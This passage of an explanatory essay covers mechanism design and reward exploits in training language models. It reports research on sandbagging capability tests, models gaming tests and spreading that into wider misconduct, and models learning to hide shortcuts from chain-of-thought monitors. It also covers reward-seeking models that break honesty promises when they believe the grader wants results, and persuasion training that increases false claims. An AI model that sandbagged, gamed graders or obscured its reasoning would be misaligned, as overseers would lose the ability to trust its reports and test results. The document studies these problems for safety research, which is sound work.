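The theory shows when it is worth testing a model that may fail on purpose (*sandbagging*). Suppose a company sets a spending limit for each model and wants tighter limits for those that tend to overspend. If the stronger of two models overspends more, the company might want to give it a $700 limit and the weaker one an $800 limit. But the stronger model could fail the hardest questions, be mistaken for the weaker one and get the $800 limit. Bergemann and colleagues show that if overspending always rises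 with ability, the company can do no better than to set one limit for all models, so the test achieves nothing. If overspending falls with ability, stronger models get higher limits and have no reason to fail on purpose. The company therefore has to know whether overspending rises or falls with ability.

### Agents that score one another

With several agents, the designer can use one agent's report to check another's. Bergemann and colleagues give an example that can be recast as a code review. Two agents review each program, and half the programs are sound. Neither agent finds a flaw in a sound program, while exactly one, equally likely to be either, finds the flaw in a flawed program. Both agents like approving programs, but the designer wants them to approve only the sound ones.

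An agent that finds a flaw knows that the other has found nothing. An agent that finds nothing thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other has found nothing either. The mechanism treats each report as a prediction of the other agent's report. If p is the probability that the prediction gives to what the other agent actually reports, the score is:

2p − (sum of the squares of all the predicted probabilities)

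For "no flaw", the sum of squares is 4/9 + 1/9, or 5/9, and for "flaw" it is 1. This gives the following scores:

| | Other agent reports no flaw | Other agent reports a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports no flaw** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Agent reports a flaw** | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that has found nothing expects 5/9 from an honest report and 1/3 from a false one. An agent that has found a flaw gets 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, even though the designer never learns directly whether the program is sound. The mechanism also subtracts whatever an agent gains from approving and allows only the action it recommends.

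Honesty is not the only equilibrium. If one agent always reports a flaw and the other never does, the first scores 1 and the second scores 1/9. Switching alone would lower the first agent's score to 7/9 or the second's to −1, so neither has a reason to change. But their reports no longer depend on the program, and they reject every program. Bergemann and colleagues prove only that the desired outcome is one of the equilibria, and they leave the design of rules that would prevent collusion for later work.

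They also describe an experiment in which Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a similar kind of scoring to train language models. This training recovered most of the accuracy the models had lost when the researchers trained them to deceive.

### Rewards that couple two agents' choices

Agents can also correct each other's biases without making any reports. Suppose two agents have to estimate the cost of a repair that should cost $100. The builder's agent would like to say $110 and the insurer's agent $90. The designer knows neither the right cost nor the size of the biases, but knows that they are equal and opposite. It adds a penalty for disagreement, so if the builder's agent says x and the insurer's says y, their payoffs are:

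builder's agent: −(x − 110)² − 4.5(x − y)²

insurer's agent: −(y − 90)² − 4.5(x − y)²

Each agent chooses its number to maximize its own payoff. Setting the derivatives to zero gives:

2(x − 110) + 9(x − y) = 0

2(y − 90) − 9(x − y) = 0

Adding the two equations gives x + y = 200. Putting this into the first equation gives x = 101 and y = 99. The sum of the squared errors falls from 200 to 2. With a weight of 49.5 instead of 4.5, the estimates would be 100.1 and 99.9.

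Bergemann and colleagues prove that such *coupled rewards* can bring both agents as close to the right action as the designer likes. Their formula also covers unequal biases, as long as the biases point in opposite directions and the designer knows how one depends on the other. For example, if the insurer's bias is always twice the builder's, the insurer's penalty must be about twice as heavy.

If the designer is wrong about the biases, the method can fail completely. When both agents are biased toward answering $110, they agree on $110 and receive no penalty.

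A heavier penalty also makes learning harder. Suppose the agents repeatedly adjust their estimates to raise their payoffs, moving each time by the slope of the payoff times a step size. With a penalty weight of 4.5, they settle at the equilibrium if the step size is below 0.1. With a weight of 49.5, the step size has to be below 0.01, or they overshoot by more each time.

### Supervisors with biases of their own

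A debate's judge has biases too, and Bergemann and colleagues ask how much power to give a weak supervisor. In their example, the right action is a number between 0 and 1 that only a strong agent can see. The agent either aims for that number or overshoots by 0.3. The supervisor can tell which kind of agent it has, but would prefer an action 0.1 above the right one. The supervisor may be able to approve or reject the agent, limit its range of actions, or set its rewards.

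A supervisor that sets the rewards can remove the agent's bias but replaces it with its own. Under Bergemann and colleagues' formulas, the designer should let the supervisor only approve or reject if the chance of a biased agent is below about 9%. The designer should let the supervisor limit the range if that chance is between about 9% and 12%, and set the rewards if it is higher.

They also construct a menu of rewards from which even a biased supervisor picks the right one. Each reward fits one possible bias of the agent. If the supervisor picks one that does not fit, the agent sometimes takes an extreme action, which the supervisor dislikes more than it likes getting its way. The designer only needs to know how large the supervisor's bias could be, but the supervisor has to estimate the agent's bias correctly. If its estimate is off by 0.05, the agent takes an extreme action 5% of the time.

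### Whether training meets the conditions

All of these mechanisms depend on *commitment*, meaning that the designer keeps to the rules it announces. This is easy within a training run, where a program calculates the rewards, but harder afterwards. A company that learns how capable a model is may want to tighten limits it had promised to loosen, and a model that expects this has a reason to fail a test of its capabilities.

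The designer must also know how the agents' biases or beliefs are related. Self-play is close to the worst case for coupled rewards because copies of one model probably have the same bias, like the two agents that both want to say $110. A trainer could try to create opposite biases by giving the agents opposing rewards, as debate does, but would still have to know how the remaining biases are related. Peer scoring requires the designer to know what each type of agent believes about the others. Qiu and colleagues used another model's predictions in place of this knowledge, and the method worked better when the agents were larger relative to that model.

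Finally, the agents have to respond to rewards as the theory predicts. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that they do when they instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice reached about the same peak accuracy as before. In Guan and Hou's experiment, however, the rewards hardly changed the prover. Some models may also learn to seek reward for its own sake, as the next section discusses.

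Even if the agents respond as predicted, a trainer may not get the desired policy. The theory treats an agent's preferences as fixed and adds the reward to them. The builder's agent still prefers to say $110 and says $101 only because of the penalty. If it later works alone, without the penalty, it will say $110 again. Trainers count on rewards to change the agent's own tendencies, a change the theory does not model.

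## Exploits in the training of language models, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to measure which habits language models pick up from competing, from exploits and from corrections. Trainers need to know this because a model carries its habits from training into other work, whereas a grid operator can close a loophole without knowing what the power companies learned from using it.

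### Winning a game and winning an audience

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play, with one model playing both sides, on three small games: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation, and Kuhn poker, in which two players bet on single cards from a deck of three. On each turn the model wrote out its reasoning and then its move. It received points only at the end of a game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. The training included no mathematics problems or examples of expert play.

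One side of a game may be easier to win from than the other, so Liu and colleagues kept a running average of the results for each side of each game. Training then reinforced the model's reasoning and moves according to this difference:

learning signal = result − average result for that side of that game

Suppose the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 points and the other averages −0.4. Subtracting these averages from the 1 point for a win makes it count for 0.6 if the model moved first and 1.4 if it moved second. Without this adjustment, models increasingly left the space for reasoning empty after 200 of the 400 training steps.

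Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7%, while one trained by self-play on Kuhn poker alone reached 43.4%. In the models' written reasoning, they found methods that carried over from the games to mathematics, such as calculating expected values and going through cases one by one. Models that trained against a fixed opponent did worse, because they could win by exploiting its weaknesses.

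Part of the gain may have little to do with games. Qwen3-4B-Base had not yet learned to follow instructions, and almost any practice at reasoning might have helped it. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2 points. But a model already trained on reasoning tasks also benefited. These results are still better evidence of transfer than the hide-and-seek agents provided.

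A second experiment used a different kind of contest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to win customers, votes and attention. For sales, the training worked like this:

1. The model reads a real product description and writes two sales pitches.
2. Twenty simulated customers, all played by the language model GPT-4o-mini but with different personalities, read both pitches, write down their thoughts and choose one.
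3. Training makes the model more likely to write pitches like the one the majority chose. In one version, the model also learns to predict the customers' thoughts.

For elections, the model wrote campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and for social media, it wrote posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then looked for false or harmful content in the messages. These are the results for the version that also predicted the audience's thoughts:

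| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: false claims | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media: false claims | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behavior | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

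Nine of the ten rates rose, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful, but most of the increases were small. If GPT-4o checked one message per source text, the number of Qwen's pitches with misrepresentations rose from about 9 to 13, which could be chance. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with false claims rose from about 17 to 49. In the same task, the number of Llama's posts with false claims fell from about 80 to 57, although its posts also became more popular.

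The paper's abstract makes sales gains and deception look more closely linked than they are. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the paper's tables these figures come from two different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3-point gain misrepresented products 5.7% more often than before training. Qwen's sales pitches won few additional customers after training, so its extra false claims seem to have added almost no sales.

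The simulated customers were at least somewhat realistic. El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches from Llama, one from before training and one from after, and people preferred the pitch from after training in 520 of 925 cases.

Both experiments rewarded a model for beating a copy of itself, so competition alone can't explain the different results. The experiments differed in how they decided the winner. In SPIRAL, a program that knew the whole state of the game applied fixed rules, so a player could not win at tic-tac-toe by misdescribing the board. El and Zou's customers saw only the two pitches and never the product description, so a false claim carried no penalty, and the rival could not point it out, as a critic can in a debate. El and Zou did not test what would happen if customers could check the claims. Liu and colleagues measured reasoning, not honesty, so their result doesn't show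 that self-play left the models as truthful as before.

### From one exploit to other misconduct

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned exploits in coding environments went on to misbehave in situations unlike those they had trained in. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that models come to treat the approval of the grader (the program or model that scores their answers) as a goal separate from doing the task.

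MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that telling the model in advance that the exploit was permitted, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, reduced the spread. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the tests try only three lists. The model can pass by storing the three right answers. If the prompt asked for a program that works, training rewards the model for deceiving the user, whereas the same code counts as following instructions if the prompt said to pass the tests by any means.

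Such permission would be useless in a market. If the FCC had explicitly allowed coded bids, it would have received the same low prices. A trainer can benefit from giving permission because the trainer cares what the model becomes, but the model still learns the exploit. Højmark and colleagues call the remedy partial and cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which undesirable habits still spread.

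A reward can also spread habits that have nothing to do with cheating. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies traits that the reward does not target but that become more common anyway. It borrows an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, it is:

change in how common a trait is = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

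Suppose half of a model's answers have a confident tone. Confident answers are right 60% of the time, the others are right 40% of the time, and each right answer earns 1 point. The average reward is 0.5. The covariance is the average of trait times reward, 0.5 × 0.6, minus the product of the two averages, 0.5 × 0.5, which comes to 0.05. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.1, so if training copies answers in proportion to their reward, confident answers rise from 50% to 60%. Nobody rewarded confidence. (Price's full equation has another term for changes that happen during copying, and real training changes a model in less orderly ways than copying does.)

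The same arithmetic applies to an exploit. If the answers that cheat on the tests also mislead the user about what the code does, rewarding the model for passing the tests will make both cheating and misleading the user more common. Closing the loophole late in training removes the reward for both behaviors but does not by itself undo what the model has already learned.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

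A trainer can often read a language model's plan in the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Market regulators rarely have such a record. FERC had to use bids and emails to reconstruct what JPMorgan's traders intended.

*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, showed that monitoring a model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, could be far more effective at catching exploits than watching only its actions and answers. GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, as it worked on programming tasks. OpenAI then made the monitor part of the reward. This helped with a little training, but *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on the paper, reports that under enough pressure the models learned to hide their intent.

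Google later found the same effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

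The percentages are easier to compare as numbers of solutions. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in its first thousand solutions, and that the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as their typical features:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

A count of telltale words would have shown a large improvement and a count of admitted shortcuts a small one, but the number of unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled.

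The run was small and not part of any production model, so its exact figures may not apply to other runs. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

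A small calculation shows why the penalty failed. Suppose an honest solution passes the tests 60% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and a pass is worth 1 point. The trainer can either deduct half a point when the reasoning mentions a shortcut or rewrite the tests so that shortcuts fail:

| | No correction | Penalty for mentioning the shortcut | Tests rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
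| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty makes honest work a better strategy than taking the shortcut openly, but taking it silently is still the best strategy. A larger penalty would not change this. Rewriting the tests would remove the model's reason to take the shortcut, openly or silently.

Companies could also retaliate without codes under the FCC's fixed menu of bids, but the FCC could still see every bid. A trainer who penalizes the visible sign of an exploit can no longer rely on such signs to find the next exploit, or to provide the evidence of intent that a general ban on manipulation would need.

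Training may teach a model to leave information out of its reasoning even when the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports small experiments in which researchers penalized models only for what they wrote in their final answers. A model penalized for mentioning in its answer that it had cheated in a certain way also stopped mentioning this in its reasoning, even where the information was relevant to the task.

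A trainer can still use a monitor to find loopholes, as long as the trainer then repairs the tests. But a trainer can easily produce much the same effect as a penalty by discarding every run in which the monitor finds a shortcut and training on the rest, because the shortcuts the monitor misses remain in the training data.

### Siding with the grader

It is hard to tell whether a model is trying to do its task or trying to please its grader, because the two usually call for the same behavior. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, separated them by changing what the model believes about the grader:

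1. They write a large set of documents which imply that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. A second set implies the reverse.
2. They train one copy of the model on each set, until it has absorbed the claims as background knowledge.
3. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

If the model cares only about what its developers want, it should follow the leadership's preference in both cases. A model that follows the grader instead is a *reward-seeker*. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would work less well, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or realize it is being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and submitted the code the user would have preferred.

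Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a single training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so these are not the versions that the public used. One task forced the model either to keep an explicit promise of honesty to its supervisor or to break it and finish the work. This is how often it broke the promise:

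| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise less often when told that the grader rewarded honesty. When told that the grader wanted results, it broke its promise almost as often as it had before reading any documents. Its good conduct in the first case apparently depended on what it thought would be rewarded.

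Højmark and colleagues tested whether the late version had merely become better at absorbing documents, using harmless preferences about programming style, such as whether to use double quotes. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, though this trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, behavior changed comparatively little over the run.

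Højmark and colleagues also used the method to study how reward-seeking relates to exploits. They tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader moved its behavior by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Training on one kind of cheating had made the model more responsive to graders, even on tasks that involved no cheating.

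The experiment can't show why a model follows the grader. The model may seek approval for its own sake, or to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further training. Models with these different motives would behave alike while a grader was present, but could behave very differently without one. In either case, good results on a safety test would be little evidence of how the model behaves when nobody is grading.

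### Why variety may not help

Trainers usually respond to a narrow bad habit by making training more varied, which can remove the habit but may also favor reward-seeking. A model that has learned a trick for one set of tests will have to drop it if the next set is different. Agents in hide-and-seek also progressed furthest when the arena changed from game to game.

Suppose training consists of 1,000 rewarded attempts, and each environment has its own trick. Training reinforces each trick 100 times if there are 10 environments, but only twice if there are 500. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, so training can reinforce that habit 1,000 times in either case. The habit's advantage over the tricks therefore grows as the environments become more varied.

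*Physics of RL* studies this idea in a mathematical toy model. In the model, reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. Each time this reasoning starts out ten times rarer, the diversity needed for it to dominate grows by a roughly constant factor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) puts such arguments into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research used it to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and checked it against real training runs. The framework predicts that, with total computation held fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

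Seeking reward and doing what the user wants both work in nearly every environment, so training on a variety of environments should favor both. The two strategies earn different rewards only where the grader makes a mistake or the model misjudges the grader, and a model that judges the grader correctly will never score worse for seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that adding more environments will stop a model from seeking reward once it has learned to. The graders' error rate probably matters more than the number of graders.

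It is also unclear how general the effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's project for a training course, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in ways that matter. Still, the result suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seekers, and that somebody could find out what determines whether it does.

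### Rules as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a reward, like a contract, cannot cover every situation. A moving company's contract might promise to have a family's boxes in their new apartment by noon without saying what the movers should do if a child is playing on the stairs. What economists call a *complete contingent contract* would specify the right action in every possible situation, but just 20 circumstances that may or may not hold produce more than a million combinations. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) takes up the argument and adds that contracts that attempt this turn out complex and strange.

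People can work under incomplete contracts because they also rely on laws and social norms. Movers know they must not knock over a child, even if their contract doesn't say so, and a court and their neighbors would hold them to that. An AI agent that has only its reward lacks this guidance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on building AI that can fill the gaps as people do, by connecting a particular instruction with the laws and norms around it.

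Inoculation prompting supports their view. Even when the environment, the exploit and the reward stay the same, a model learns something different if it has been told that the exploit is acceptable. How a model interprets a rule therefore affects what it learns from breaking it. The scarcity of unhackable rewards also supports their view, as does the fact that JPMorgan kept finding new strategies as grid operators changed their rules.

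The reply is that most exploits have much simpler causes, such as tests that check only three lists or customers who can't see the product, and a designer can fix these without teaching the agent any norms. After California's grid operator banned payments for canceled exports, it found no further cases. The late version of o3 broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a grader that actually rewarded honesty might help a good deal. But norms that are only put into words can be weak. El and Zou told their models to be truthful, then rewarded them for persuading people, and false claims increased in most cases.

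Nobody can say whether better environments would remove most exploits, because nobody has a complete list, but the answer must depend on the task. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 possible positions, and a program can decide correctly what is allowed in each one. A programming assistant with access to a company's files can take far more actions than anyone could list. The case for better environments is therefore strongest for closed games and weaker for the open-ended work that companies want their models to do, where the case for norms is strongest.

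The difficulty for Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield is that models usually have to learn norms through training too. If a judge gives points for respecting the norms, the model may learn to follow them or only to do what the judge rewards, and its behavior will look the same either way. One way to tell which it learned would be to repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment by convincing the model that the judge no longer rewards keeping promises, then checking whether it still keeps them.
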